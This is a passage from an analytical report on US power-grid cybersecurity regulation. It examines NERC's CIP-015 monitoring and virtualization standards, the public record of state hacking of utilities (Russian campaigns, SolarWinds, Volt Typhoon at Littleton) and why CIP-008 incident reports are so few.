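Five power industry associations objected because they wanted companies to spend limited money and staff on the most critical networks. They proposed a study of the threat before any extension. They also argued that some access-control systems are less dangerous than others, because a system that only records logins cannot let anyone in. FERC answered that an intruder could read those records to learn how to get in. It rejected the study because it considered the threat well documented. It noted that two of the three incidents in NERC's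 annual report for 2024 were attempts to compromise access-control systems outside the perimeter. Three incidents are too few to measure how common such attacks are, but the two attempts show that attackers try this route.

The associations' warning about false alarms is harder to dismiss. Suppose a utility's sensors see 500,000 connections a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000. Investigating the 50 false alarms would take 12.5 hours a day at 15 minutes each. FERC answered that companies can set alert thresholds to flag only traffic with signs of malicious intent. If a higher threshold meant that only one connection in 100,000 was wrongly flagged, the work would fall to 75 minutes a day. But an intruder who uses ordinary tools shows few signs of malicious intent, so a higher threshold may also miss the intruders the rule is meant to catch.

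### The follow-up standard and its dates

The industry accepted the extension more readily than these objections suggest. CIP-015-2 won 84.33% approval in its first ballot, according to Dragos' *NERC CIP-015-2*, and Nozomi Networks' *Get Ready* reports that it passed its final ballot on March 5, 2026. FERC approved the standard on August 10, 2026, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*. Both companies sell network monitoring. On their own initiative, the drafters had also extended the standard to the shared hardware that runs virtual machines.

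So at the end of 2026 both versions have FERC's approval, but neither is in force. Dragos gives this schedule for US companies.

| Deadline | What companies must monitor |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2028 | Traffic inside the perimeters of high-impact and medium-impact control centres |
| October 1, 2029 | Access-control systems for those control centres |
| October 1, 2030 | Traffic inside the perimeters of other medium-impact sites with outside connections, such as substations and power plants |
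| October 1, 2031 | Access-control systems for those other sites |

CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1 in October 2029 and covers the supporting shared hardware from then on. *Internal Network Security Monitoring*, a Texas RE slide deck (Georgoulis, 2026), gives the same dates for CIP-015-1's two deadlines, in 2028 and 2030.

### What each requirement asks for

Part 1.1 of NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires a company to collect traffic from its protected networks, using a "risk-based rationale" to decide where. A network switch can send a sensor a copy of the traffic, so the sensor doesn't need to send anything to a delicate controller, as an active scan would. The auditor can compare the sensors with a network diagram and read the rationale. The standard sets no minimum share of the network to monitor, so a company might cover its busiest links and leave a quiet one unmonitored.

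Part 1.2 requires at least one method of detecting anomalous activity in that traffic. The company decides what counts as anomalous. Many companies will probably record a baseline of normal traffic and look for departures from it, but NERC accepts other methods. If an intruder is already in the network when a company records its baseline, the intruder's connections may count as normal.

Part 1.3 requires the company to have a method for evaluating each anomaly and deciding what to do next, which may mean starting its incident response plan. CIP-015 sets no deadline for evaluating signs of a break-in, although CIP-007 gives a company 35 days to evaluate a patch.

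Under Requirement R2, the company must keep data on activity it has judged anomalous, at least until it has finished dealing with that activity. It may discard the rest. So if the sensors miss an intruder's arrival, the record of it may be gone by the time anyone discovers the intrusion, as can happen under the 90-day rule for device logs.

Under Requirement R3, the company must protect the data from unauthorised deletion or changes, because an intruder would want to remove the record of the intrusion. An auditor can test this more directly by asking who has permission to delete the files and checking the settings on the server.

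### Passing the audit and missing the intruder

A utility could have the sensors, comply with every requirement and still miss an intruder. The sensors might be in the wrong place, the alert threshold might be too high, or a tired analyst might close the alert. NERC's severity levels for violations cover utilities that do not collect traffic or have no method of detecting or evaluating anomalies, but not utilities whose methods work badly.

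An auditor can choose 30 alerts from the past year and ask what the analysts did about each. This should reveal a company that ignores its alarms, but it will miss an intruder who never triggered an alert, because the auditor can only choose from recorded alerts. Sampling from a device inventory misses unlisted devices for the same reason.

NERC's examples of acceptable evidence are almost all documents, such as a description of the data feeds or a record of configuration settings. FERC acknowledged in Order No. 907 that auditors "rely on the entity's documentation". It estimated that the paperwork would take each company 340 hours, or about $29,000, a year for the first three years. Companies may still be unsure what auditors will accept, since WECC's slides on preparing for the standard include "What does compliance evidence need to include?" among the open questions.

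A harmless test would address this gap better than fines. With the operators' agreement, someone could connect an unfamiliar laptop to a protected network and see whether the analysts notice, and how long they take. Spangenberg recommends testing traffic collection when a company upgrades its control-room software, but CIP-015 does not require any test of whether people detect an intruder. Fining any utility that misses an intruder would be a mistake, because even a careful company can miss a skilled one, and fines can discourage companies from looking for problems.

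Even without such tests, the standard will probably make some utilities safer. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the industrial environments it assessed. Dragos sells monitoring, and its clients may not be typical of utilities. But if the figure is roughly right for the companies that CIP-015 covers, many of them will have to install monitoring where they now have little or none.

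### Beyond the perimeter

FERC changed the perimeter rules on March 19, 2026, by approving eleven revised standards for virtualization. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) says that some concepts in the standards had hardly changed in more than two decades. The 2003 interim standard treated a computer as a physical object, and the standards now in force still do. That fits poorly when one machine hosts several virtual computers that software can create, move or delete within minutes.

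The new version of CIP-005 lets a company choose how to control traffic through its network perimeter, instead of requiring it to do so at an access point on the edge. The company must allow only the communications it needs and block the rest, except for some time-sensitive signals between protective devices. One option is a "zero trust" design, which checks each request close to the server or program it is meant for, instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. An attacker with a stolen password might then get into only one server.

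Companies can keep their existing perimeters, so many may change little except their documents. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) estimates that ten of the eleven standards will each add 57.7 hours of paperwork for about 400 companies. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) gives July 1, 2028 as the standards' effective date, although companies can adopt them earlier.

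### Who decides on an exception

The main dispute over these standards concerned equipment that cannot do what a rule requires. Under the older standards, a company could apply for an exception to requirements that applied "where technically feasible". It had to justify the request, propose other protection, and plan to eventually end the exception. NERC proposed replacing this process with the phrase "per system capability", which would let a company decide for itself that a device could not comply and choose an equally effective alternative. The company would have to document the device's limitation and be ready to show it to an auditor.

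Utilities complained that the old procedure could delay improvements. A company with an approved exception for a door-control panel had to seek approval again when it installed another of the same kind, even though the risk and the remedy were the same. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, called the procedure lengthy and burdensome. NERC said the number of companies using exceptions had been stable and did not expect the new wording to change the number much.

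FERC worried that neither it nor NERC would know how many exceptions companies were taking, apart from those auditors happened to find. FERC had reason to doubt NERC's forecast, because the new phrase also appears in six requirements that had never allowed an exception. The Edison Electric Institute expected companies to need more exceptions as standards begin to require features missing from equipment such as protective relays. FERC also noticed that the duty to provide alternative protection was in NERC's filings but not in the standards.

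FERC let companies decide for themselves but added oversight. NERC must publish criteria for using an exception, including the duty to provide other protection. Companies must report each exception and what they have done instead, and NERC must give FERC anonymous totals every year. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a utility can protect a new door panel without waiting for permission, and its Regional Entity will know which exceptions to examine at the next audit. But nobody has to check the alternative before the company relies on it, so a poor one could stay in place until the audit.

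FERC wants the criteria ready before any company adopts the standards early, which the implementation plan allows from late November 2026. The first annual report is due around July 2029, a year after the standards become mandatory.

### Slow rules and quick intruders

One practitioner told Sahin and colleagues that a new standard can take two to four years to come into force, and wondered whether the monitoring technology would still be the same by then. Eight of the 22 practitioners mentioned CIP-015 as a faster case because drafting it took only about a year, although the full timetable is longer.

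| Stage of CIP-015-1 | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From FERC's order to NERC's filing | 17 months |
| From filing to FERC's approval | 12 months |
| From approval to the first deadline | 39 months |
| Total | 68 months |

Even if the drafters had finished in a day, the first deadline would have come more than four years after FERC's order. An intruder needs far less time. FERC cites federal guidance that someone inside a network can remain undetected "for days or even months", as well as Volt Typhoon, whose hackers study a target in advance. Someone who broke into a control centre on the day of the 2023 order would have more than five and a half years before any CIP standard required the utility to monitor for intruders there.

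A practitioner who had helped draft standards defended the slow process by arguing that a badly designed rule can damage the grid, for instance by closing the small plants that restart it after a blackout. Seventeen of the 22 described the search for consensus as effective but inherently slow. The argument about damage to the grid is weaker for CIP-015 than for most rules, because CIP-015 excludes low-impact plants and a sensor that only monitors network traffic is unlikely to trip a generator.

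It does justify some of the 39 months. Utilities have to buy equipment, train analysts and perhaps wait for planned outages to install sensors. One practitioner who had implemented, audited and drafted standards thought people did not yet understand how large the effect of CIP-015 would be, and blamed a process in which vendors did not share the utilities' sensitivities. Six practitioners said that drafting teams had too many vendors and too few people from utilities.

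Some of the delay has more ordinary causes. The volunteers on drafting teams have other jobs, and one said it takes time to find a date when enough of a 20-person team can meet. Another practitioner considered joining a team but could not see how to fit the meetings around his work. Some members also have reasons to resist, and one drafter said small utilities have sent people to teams "just to make sure that lows do not get included". NERC was working on 82 outstanding FERC directives in November 2024, so hurrying one standard could hold up another.

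A firm deadline seems to speed up changes to the standards. FERC gave NERC twelve months to extend CIP-015 to access-control systems, and within that time NERC drafted the change, won the ballots and got FERC's approval, though amending an existing standard is easier than writing a new one. The virtualization standards had no such deadline. They came from a project that NERC began in 2016, which also dealt with other CIP changes, and FERC approved them 20 months after NERC filed them.

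FERC and NERC could also shorten the wait after approval by staging the deadlines. The present schedule gives control centres a single deadline of October 2028 to meet every part of CIP-015-1. A company could probably install one sensor at its most important control centre, and have someone review the alerts, well before it could monitor all of its protected networks. An early deadline for that first sensor would have left fewer utilities with no monitoring inside their networks in the meantime.

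## State intrusions into US utilities

US officials attribute several break-ins at American power companies to hackers working for the Russian and Chinese governments. Such a break-in can test the CIP standards only if the public knows which company the hackers entered, whether CIP applied to it, and what impact rating its systems had. The public also needs to know how far the hackers got, how long they stayed, who discovered them, and which requirement should have stopped or revealed them.

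Even for the best-documented cases, many of the answers are missing.

| Victim | CIP duties and rating | How far the hackers got | How long they stayed | Who discovered them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Creek, a nuclear plant operator in Kansas, by 2017 | Rating unknown | Office network | Unknown | Unknown |
| An unnamed renewable generator, 2017 | Unknown, but probably low impact at most | Controls of one or two wind turbines | Unknown | A monitoring programme, according to the Energy Secretary |
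| Utilities with tampered SolarWinds software, 2020 | Mixed | In most cases, no sign of activity after installation | Up to nine months | FireEye, a security company |
| Littleton, a town utility in Massachusetts, 2023 | Unknown, but probably none | Near the control systems or inside them, depending on the account | About 300 days | The FBI |

### Russia's campaign against suppliers and utilities

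In August 2021 a Kansas grand jury indicted three officers of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the charges, which prosecutors made public in March 2022. According to the indictment, the hackers broke into companies that make control systems between 2012 and 2014 and hid malware in genuine software updates. By this and other methods they infected more than 17,000 devices in the United States and abroad, including controllers at power companies.

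Between 2014 and 2017, the indicted Russians allegedly sent deceptive emails to more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and other organisations. No court has tested these allegations. E&E News (2018) reported that the Russian government denied involvement in the 2017 attacks. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), an advisory written with the FBI and the Energy Department, dates the widespread targeting of US energy companies to 2016–2018.

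The hackers often reached utilities through smaller companies that already dealt with them. *Russian Activity Against Critical Infrastructure* (2018), a set of Department of Homeland Security briefing slides, describes a supplier that the hackers broke into in early 2016 and then left alone for more than a year. They later used this supplier to get into several utilities, and used another victim's network to send deceptive emails to utility staff.

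One of the hackers' tricks was a Word document that fetched its template from a server they controlled. When the server requested a login, the victim's computer automatically sent a scrambled version of the user's password. Once inside a network, the hackers planted shortcut files in shared folders, with icons stored on their own server. Every time an employee opened one of these folders, the computer sent the employee's scrambled password again, so the hackers could get new passwords even after a utility changed the old ones.

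The hackers then logged in much as an employee would, through webmail, remote desktop software or the company's VPN. According to DHS, every victim had at least one internet-facing system that required only one proof of identity. CIP-005 requires more than one for remote access to protected networks at high-impact and medium-impact sites, but it doesn't cover webmail or an office network. A utility could therefore meet every CIP requirement and still let these hackers into its office computers.

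The intruders did take information about control systems from office computers, including layout diagrams and vendor documents. This theft is the campaign's closest test of an audited requirement. CIP-011 requires companies to protect sensitive information about high-impact and medium-impact systems wherever they keep it, even on an office server. If the stolen diagrams described such systems, the protection failed to stop the theft. But neither agency identifies the companies or the systems, and a company could comply with CIP-011 and still lose a file to someone using an employee's password.

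According to the slides, the hackers next copied remote-access settings from a "jumpbox", a computer that staff use to cross from one network to another, and then took configuration data and screenshots from the screens operators use to control equipment. The jumpbox resembles the intermediate system that CIP-005 requires. If it belonged to a medium-impact site, the hackers got past an audited control, but DHS doesn't give the site's rating. CISA was more cautious in 2022 and wrote that the stolen control-system information came from office networks and "possibly" from operational technology.

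The Justice Department's announcement names only one US power company, Wolf Creek, as a victim of the deceptive emails. The hackers entered its business network, whose computers had no direct connection to control equipment. The case provides little evidence for or against CIP, which does not cover business networks and exempts nuclear plant systems that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates under a cybersecurity plan.

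Alrich (2018) saw the campaign as an argument for CIP-013, the supplier standard, because "all the Russian attacks were supply chain attacks". CIP-013 was still in draft when most of them took place. Today, according to MRO's *Supply Chain Compromise*, CIP-005 regulates suppliers' remote access to high-impact and medium-impact equipment, and CIP-003 has narrower rules for low-impact equipment. These rules would help against hackers who used a supplier's own connection to a control system, but much less against hackers who stole an employee's password by sending an email from a supplier's hacked account.

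### Control rooms or two wind turbines

In July 2018 the Department of Homeland Security held a series of public briefings on the campaign. At the first, on July 23, the department's control-systems chief, Jonathan Homer, said the hackers "got to the point that they could turn the switches, but they didn't". The Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers had reached the control rooms of US utilities and that there were hundreds of victims.

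The department began to correct this impression the next day. A spokesperson told Power Magazine (*DHS Warns that Russians Hacked Control Rooms*) that the hackers had targeted hundreds of companies, but that the control system they entered belonged to "a very small generation asset". A week later Christopher Krebs, a senior official at the department, said that the first briefing had lacked context and that the site produced renewable energy. Tom Fanning, head of the utility Southern Company, said the hackers seemed to have reached "one or two wind turbines".

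The accounts differ less than the headlines did. According to E&E News' *Russian hacking attempts alarm election and energy watchers*, Homer himself said at the first briefing that the hackers had reached the controls of a small generator "in at least one case". That wording leaves open whether there were others, whereas Krebs said, according to Utility Dive, that this was the only power asset hackers had successfully accessed. CISA's "possibly" in 2022 does not settle this remaining disagreement.

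Krebs and Fanning both had reasons to calm the public. Robert Lee, head of the security company Dragos, had a commercial reason to alarm it, since fear of hackers helps sell his products. But he called the talk of blackouts misleading and told Power Magazine that the activity was "more akin to reconnaissance into sensitive networks". His statement makes it more likely that the generator was an exception.

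CIP required very little, if it applied at all, in the one confirmed entry into a control system. The entry involved two wind turbines, which might produce five megawatts, far below the 1,500 megawatts at which a control centre for power plants becomes medium impact. If they belonged to a larger wind farm, the farm might have been on NERC's register with a low rating, but most of the security-plan requirements for low-impact systems took effect only in 2020.

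The attempts on other utilities may be better evidence for the standards. According to DHS, the hackers' intended targets included large generation and transmission companies with sophisticated networks, and the hackers got into several utilities. But the only control system they are confirmed to have entered was at a very small site. One would expect this if network boundaries at the larger companies had held. Krebs said that "for the most part, the defenses across the system worked", but he didn't say which defences or whether CIP required them. The hackers may also have chosen to stop once they had the diagrams they wanted.

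According to the slides, DHS asked victims in 2018 to report any case in which the hackers had passed multifactor authentication, which suggests that it knew of few such cases or none. This is mildly encouraging for the multifactor rule in CIP-005, but the hackers had so many systems protected only by a password to choose from that they had little need to try anything harder.

No public account credits a CIP audit with finding the campaign. Rick Perry, then Energy Secretary, said the intrusion probably would not have been discovered without a programme that puts government-backed sensors at the edge of utilities' networks. At the time, he was trying to double the number of utilities in the programme, so he had a reason to praise it.

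### The SolarWinds update

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had broken into its network through Orion, a widely used network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds. The hackers, whom US officials linked to Russian intelligence, had been putting malware in Orion's updates since that spring, so customers installed it themselves.

NERC sent power companies a questionnaire about the SolarWinds backdoor, due on January 5, 2021. It covered both office networks and the operational technology networks that run equipment, according to CyberScoop's *Grid regulator warns utilities of risk of SolarWinds backdoor, asks how exposed*. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of electric utilities downloaded SolarWinds backdoor, regulator says* reported that about a quarter of roughly 1,500 utilities had installed the tampered SolarWinds software. A minority of these used it in their operational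 technology networks.

A utility could install the update without the attackers ever using it to explore its network. Manny Cancel, who then ran the E-ISAC, said the "overwhelming majority" of utilities had seen no traffic between the malware and its operators. The E-ISAC later wrote that the compromise had "impacted 25% of electric utilities", which is accurate only if "impacted" includes companies that merely installed the update.

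Cancel's statement shows that utilities suffered little harm, as far as is known, but it's weak evidence that their defences worked. The hackers compromised at least nine federal agencies and 100 companies, about 0.6% of the roughly 18,000 customers who received the tampered software, according to The Hill's *Experts see 'unprecedented' increase in hackers targeting electric grid*. If they had picked their victims at random, they would have broken into only two or three of the 375 utilities on average, with about a 10% chance of breaking into none. Cancel also said that the electricity sector did not appear to be a target. If so, even a poorly defended utility would probably have escaped.

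The count may also be incomplete. Cybersecurity Dive reported that FERC and E-ISAC staff found signs of compromise on networks that did not use the SolarWinds software. A utility that truthfully told NERC it had never installed Orion could therefore still have had the hackers in its network. David Doggett of the security company Red Balloon told Utility Dive that nobody could yet be confident there had been no later activity.

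The rules for suppliers and software would probably not have stopped the update. CIP-010 now requires companies to verify the source of software for their more important systems and check that nobody has altered it since. The tampered update would have passed because it came from SolarWinds with a valid digital signature. Inside Privacy's *FERC Approves New Cybersecurity Standards for Supply Chain Risk Management* notes that FERC gave companies 18 months to implement the supplier standards, and they became enforceable only in October 2020, after many customers had installed the malware. Protect Our Power's *SolarWinds Hack Reinforces Critical National Importance of Securing Electric Grid Supply Chain* argues that even a utility with an excellent supplier-risk plan can miss a compromised vendor.

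CIP-005 had a better chance of limiting the damage. The malware needed to contact a server on the internet for instructions. If Orion ran inside a protected network that blocked all outgoing traffic that had no recorded purpose, the malware could not have reached its operators. Such blocking may have protected some utilities, but NERC's published figures do not show how many, or which impact ratings the affected systems had. FERC's later audits found at least one company whose firewall still allowed unnecessary outgoing connections.

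NERC (2021) responded to the growing threat by calling for a review of the criteria that divide equipment into high, medium and low impact, among other changes. The SolarWinds attack is a good reason for that review, because one supplier's update reached hundreds of companies at once, however their equipment was rated.

### Volt Typhoon in Littleton

Microsoft and CISA first reported publicly on the Chinese group Volt Typhoon in May 2023. According to Ball, the monitoring programme that Perry praised had been sending participants reports about the group since October 2022.

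The best-known utility victim is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility serving two Massachusetts towns. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025) reports that the group had been in its systems since February 2023 and that the utility noticed shortly before Thanksgiving. Even if the hackers entered on February 1, only 294 days had passed by the day before Thanksgiving, so the widely reported figure of more than 300 days probably includes some of the time it took to remove them.

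Miller told a congressional commission on relations with China that Littleton discovered the break-in only after the FBI alerted the utility (*Patrick Miller Testimony*, 2025). Littleton was already installing network monitoring from Dragos, partly through a government-funded programme for public utilities, and sped up the work. Dragos (2025) then found the hackers moving between computers through file sharing and remote desktop connections, which staff also use. Dragos says the hackers did not take sensitive customer data, and that Littleton changed the design of its network to remove any advantage they had gained.

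The accounts differ on how far the hackers got. Miller says they infiltrated the utility's operational technology, while Dragos says only that it saw them "close to" that technology. Dragos also says that one of Littleton's earlier problems was that office and control traffic shared a network, so there may have been no clear boundary for the hackers to cross. Both say the hackers collected data about the control systems.

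Dragos is the only public source for most of the technical details, and its case study is also an advertisement. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* notes that the case study focuses on Dragos's own products. Two of Littleton's managers praise Dragos in the case study, so the utility presumably accepts the main facts. No federal agency appears to have published its own account.

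None of these accounts mentions CIP. Littleton distributes power locally, which the CIP standards mostly don't cover. A distribution company can still have CIP duties if it owns certain equipment that protects the wider grid, such as a system that automatically cuts off at least 300 megawatts of demand in an emergency. Two small towns are very unlikely to use that much electricity, so Littleton probably had no CIP duties for the systems in question unless it also owned transmission equipment. SecurityWeek's headline says the hackers were in the "US electric grid", which is true in the everyday sense, but they were probably not in the part of the grid that CIP covers.

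CIP-005 would have required a utility with medium-impact systems to separate control traffic from office traffic, which Littleton had not done. CIP-007 would have required it to log events such as successful and failed logins. Those logs might not have revealed hackers who used valid accounts, and CIP-015, the standard meant to catch them, does not take effect until 2028. So a compliant utility would have been harder to enter than Littleton, but it might not have discovered the hackers much sooner.

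### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Officials have continued to warn about Volt Typhoon without naming many victims. Zachary Tudor of Idaho National Laboratory told a House hearing in December 2025 that the group had infiltrated US utility networks to prepare for disruption, according to The Washington Times (2025). Ball told the same hearing that the group remained active, though the E-ISAC knew of no specific, credible and imminent threat to the grid. Hackers who are already inside and waiting may give no sign of an imminent attack, so the lack of a known threat is not reassuring.

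The newest claims come mainly from Dragos. In 2026 its chief executive told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that a second group, which Dragos calls Sylvanite, breaks into networks and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. Dragos links the two groups to attacks on Ivanti software and on Trimble Cityworks, which organisations use to map and manage their equipment. Dragos says the stolen data could help someone plan precise attacks on electric and water utilities.

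The government had separately ordered federal agencies to fix the flaw in Cityworks, so there is evidence besides Dragos's account that the software was dangerous. Only Dragos's account supports the link between the two groups. A map of a utility's equipment would probably be on an office computer, like the diagrams in the Russian campaign. If the map showed how to reach a medium-impact system, CIP-011 might apply to it.

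According to Ball, thousands of North Korean operatives use false identities and AI tools to get remote IT jobs at North American companies, including infrastructure companies. An operative who applied to a utility would directly test CIP-004, which requires a utility to confirm a person's identity and check their criminal record before giving them access to its more important systems. Someone with a convincing stolen identity could pass both checks. But Ball doesn't name a utility that hired such a person or say whether the checks caught anyone.

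### Evidence about audited controls

The public record doesn't show a CIP requirement stopping a state hacker at a system it covered, or failing to stop one, in any of these cases. The Russian jumpbox and the blocked SolarWinds traffic come closest, but treating them as tests would require knowing the system's rating in the first case and whether any utility actually blocked the traffic in the second.

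Auditors would not have examined Wolf Creek's business network, and they probably had no reason to visit Littleton, so it isn't fair to cite either case as a failure of CIP audits. Both cases do support Weiss's and Alrich's complaint that the standards leave out places where attackers go. That gap in coverage is a different problem from rules that companies follow without becoming safer, and it needs a different remedy.

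No state break-in at a high-impact system appears to be publicly known, which defenders of the standards can cite in their favour. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely such a break-in would be to become public. If hackers had entered ten high-impact control centres, and each case had a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be only 11%. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of hearing about none would be 60%.

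The true chance could well be closer to 5% than to 20%. Littleton, a small utility, became a public example because it agreed to appear in a vendor's case study, which a large company's lawyers might never allow. DHS did not name the wind generator's owner, and NERC did not name the utilities where SolarWinds malware contacted its operators, if there were any. A list of known victims will therefore overrepresent small utilities, even if large ones are no better defended.

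The government and the industry may already hold better evidence. An investigator who removes hackers from a utility usually learns how they got in, and the Regional Entity has the utility's audit record, but people rarely compare the two. The E-ISAC, which receives reports of many intrusions, is separate from NERC's enforcement staff so that companies can report them without fear of a fine. This separation is sensible, but it means nobody routinely checks whether a hacked utility had recently passed an audit of the rule that should have kept the hackers out.

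A national laboratory could make that comparison without passing anything to enforcement staff. It could publish an anonymous entry for each case, such as "medium-impact control centre, hackers inside for 140 days, entry by stolen password, remote-access rule audited the year before with no violation". One such entry would be better evidence of whether the audits work than all the public accounts of Littleton. But the utilities would have to trust the laboratory to keep their names secret, and the entries would have to leave out any weakness the utilities had not yet fixed.

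## What few reported incidents can and cannot show

Only a few break-ins by state hackers are public, but power companies must report cyber incidents whoever causes them, and NERC publishes an annual count. Companies filed 17 reports under the CIP standards in the five years to 2025. The count could be low because utilities keep intruders out, or because they fail to notice or report them.

### Two reporting channels

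CIP-008 requires companies to report to the E-ISAC and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. NERC's *Cyber Security — Incident Reporting and Response Planning* (2019) defines a "Cyber Security Incident" as a malicious act or suspicious event that compromises, or attempts to compromise, the perimeter or the electronic access controls of a high- or medium-impact system, or that disrupts, or attempts to disrupt, any BES Cyber System.

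An incident is "Reportable" only if it compromised or disrupted a system that the grid relies on, or the electronic perimeter or access controls of a high- or medium-impact system. The label is confusing because companies must also report some attempts that are not "Reportable".

The second channel is Form OE-417, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*. It covers storms, equipment failures and physical attacks as well as cyber events, and it extends to distribution networks. A company that doesn't file can face criminal fines.

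| Event | Deadline under CIP-008 | Deadline for OE-417 |
|---|---|---|
| A "Reportable" incident | One hour | One hour |
| Another cyber event that interrupts the electrical system | None of its own | One hour |
| A cyber event that could affect the grid's reliability | None of its own | Six hours |
| An attempt to compromise a high-impact or medium-impact system | End of the next day | End of the next day |
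| Complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for 30 minutes, from any cause | None of its own | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later |

Companies must send updates under CIP-008 within seven days, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Incident Response and Incident Management* (2020). The Energy Department wants a final report within 72 hours. NERC accepts the department's form, and a company can tick boxes on it to have copies sent to the E-ISAC and CISA.

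The one-hour reporting limit under CIP-008 starts when the company determines that a compromise has happened, so a report can be on time even if the intruder went undetected for six months.

Quiet intrusions at small sites may never count as reportable incidents. Control Global's *NERC cybersecurity incident reporting is obscuring the truth* (2023) describes a 2018 case in which strangers on the internet had access for seven months to a connection that could operate equipment at a substation. The login details had appeared on a Russian-based site. The case was not reportable because the facility was low impact. It might not be reportable today either, because the current definition covers low-impact systems only when someone disrupts them or tries to.

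### What companies have reported

NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) counts two CIP-008 reports in 2021, eight in 2022, and three each in 2023 and 2024. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) reports one in 2025, the fewest on record.

NERC classed none of the 16 reports from 2021 to 2024 as "Reportable", and none is known to have involved a loss of power to customers. NERC found no effect on reliable operation in 2022, 2023 or 2024.

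That classification is questionable. NERC's *2022 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2023) describes an attacker who used a known flaw to get into several firewalls, changed their rules and created administrator accounts before anyone noticed. The firewalls were part of an electronic access-control system, and compromising such a system at a high- or medium-impact site is "Reportable" by definition. NERC does not give the site's rating or explain why the case did not count as Reportable.

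A case from the following year shows how narrow the definition of "Reportable" is. According to NERC's *2023 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2024), a vendor got into a company's badge system and gave 19 uncleared vendor employees access to high-impact systems. NERC called this an attempt to compromise. The definition does not mention badge systems or physical perimeters, so that label may be correct even though the employees had access.

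The reports from 2024 are much less dramatic. One company reported 20 alerts about failed logins from addresses in Wyoming and Florida. Another reported two waves of failed logins that locked employees out of their accounts, and a third blocked a foreign computer that was scanning its control network. NERC credited the companies' controls in all three cases. But Miller, in *Four Years In*, asks how the attacker in the first case reached the machine that received the login attempts, since such machines usually sit well behind a company's outer defences.

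The fall from eight reports to one is weak evidence of a trend. Even if companies filed at a steady average of 3.4 reports a year, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing eight or more in at least one year of a five-year period.

### The Energy Department's higher numbers

Control Global, which has published much of Weiss's criticism of the standards, compared NERC's eight reports for 2022 with that year's OE-417 filings. It counted ten cyberattacks in the filings, one of which affected 80,000 customers, and 35 complete losses of monitoring or control at staffed control centres. It accused NERC of obscuring the truth.

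The 35 cases don't prove much, because the form requires a report whatever the cause, and a failed software update or a cut cable can make a control centre lose its screens. Control Global counts all 35 as cyber incidents, while NERC counts only malicious or suspicious events.

The ten attacks are harder to dismiss, although some may have hit distribution or office networks that CIP-008 does not cover. The attack that affected 80,000 customers seems to contradict Ball's statement that no cyberattack has caused a loss of power in North America, but the form records customers "affected", who may not have lost power. Matching the two sets of reports case by case would resolve much of this uncertainty, and Control Global wants FERC to make NERC disclose what the OE-417 filings contain.

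### Why reporting attempts changed so little

Before 2021, companies had to report an incident only if it had compromised or disrupted a task that the grid's reliability depended on. FERC was concerned that this threshold understated the threat, so in Order No. 848 (2018) it told NERC to make companies report attempts too. The new rule took effect on January 1, 2021. NERC later found no "material change" in the number of incidents (*Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold*).

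The main reason is probably that the standard leaves each company to write its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. All 22 practitioners whom Sahin and colleagues interviewed found it hard to tell which incidents to report. One asked whether a failed login, a scan of the network's edge or an unsuccessful badge swipe should count. Another said utilities face hundreds or thousands of attempts a day, and added, "We could report a bunch of noises or we report nothing."

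A single utility that saw 100 attempts a day would have 36,500 a year, yet the whole industry filed one report in 2025. Practitioners and the companies that file reports clearly define an attempt differently. It is also very unlikely that only one company in 2024 had 20 suspicious failed logins. The number of reported attempts therefore mostly reflects how companies interpret the rule.

In NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold SAR*, a member of NERC's compliance staff says audits found companies using the standard's flexibility to "write themselves out of reporting". Their definitions of an attempted attack depended on the attacker's intent, which is hard to prove. A company with such a definition could follow its own procedure and never report anything.

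Eight practitioners said distrust also makes utilities hesitate to report, and one blamed "fear of what happens after that". Two worried about how safely outsiders would handle the information. Miller adds that some companies tell the E-ISAC only what the rules explicitly require because they fear compliance investigations. The E-ISAC is separate from NERC's enforcement staff, but a report that an intruder used an old, unpatched flaw could still suggest a violation of the patching rule.

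Five practitioners mentioned the reporting deadlines. Many utilities have nobody watching for alerts around the clock, and one practitioner said that staff think about stopping a compromise before they think about reporting it. Another expected utilities to report more slowly if the agency could not send anyone to help.

Distrust probably isn't the whole explanation, because companies report hundreds of their own rule violations every year. A missed 35-day deadline is easy to recognise, but a company can argue about whether a failed login counts as an attempt.

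NERC has been trying to fix the definition since 2022, when its *Standard Authorization Request (SAR)* (2022) proposed a minimum expectation for what counts as an attempt. Many companies replied that no change was needed, and many objected to filing multiple reports, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023). One form can already go to all the agencies, which weakens the second objection. NERC's *Standard Authorization Request (SAR)* (2023) continued the project and gave it the task of clarifying what an attempt is. More than two years later, NERC was still seeking members for the drafting team, according to its *Standards Announcement Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* (2025).

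### Four explanations for a low count

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but each predicts something that the others don't.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities have good defences | Testers who pose as intruders rarely get in | Results of controlled break-ins |
| Attackers are waiting | Searches find intruders who have done no damage yet | Results of searches by outside specialists |
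| Utilities fail to detect intruders | Reports rise after utilities install better sensors | Dates of entry and discovery, and who made the discovery |
| Utilities detect intruders but don't report them | Utilities' own records contain incidents that the E-ISAC never received | A comparison of those records with the filings |

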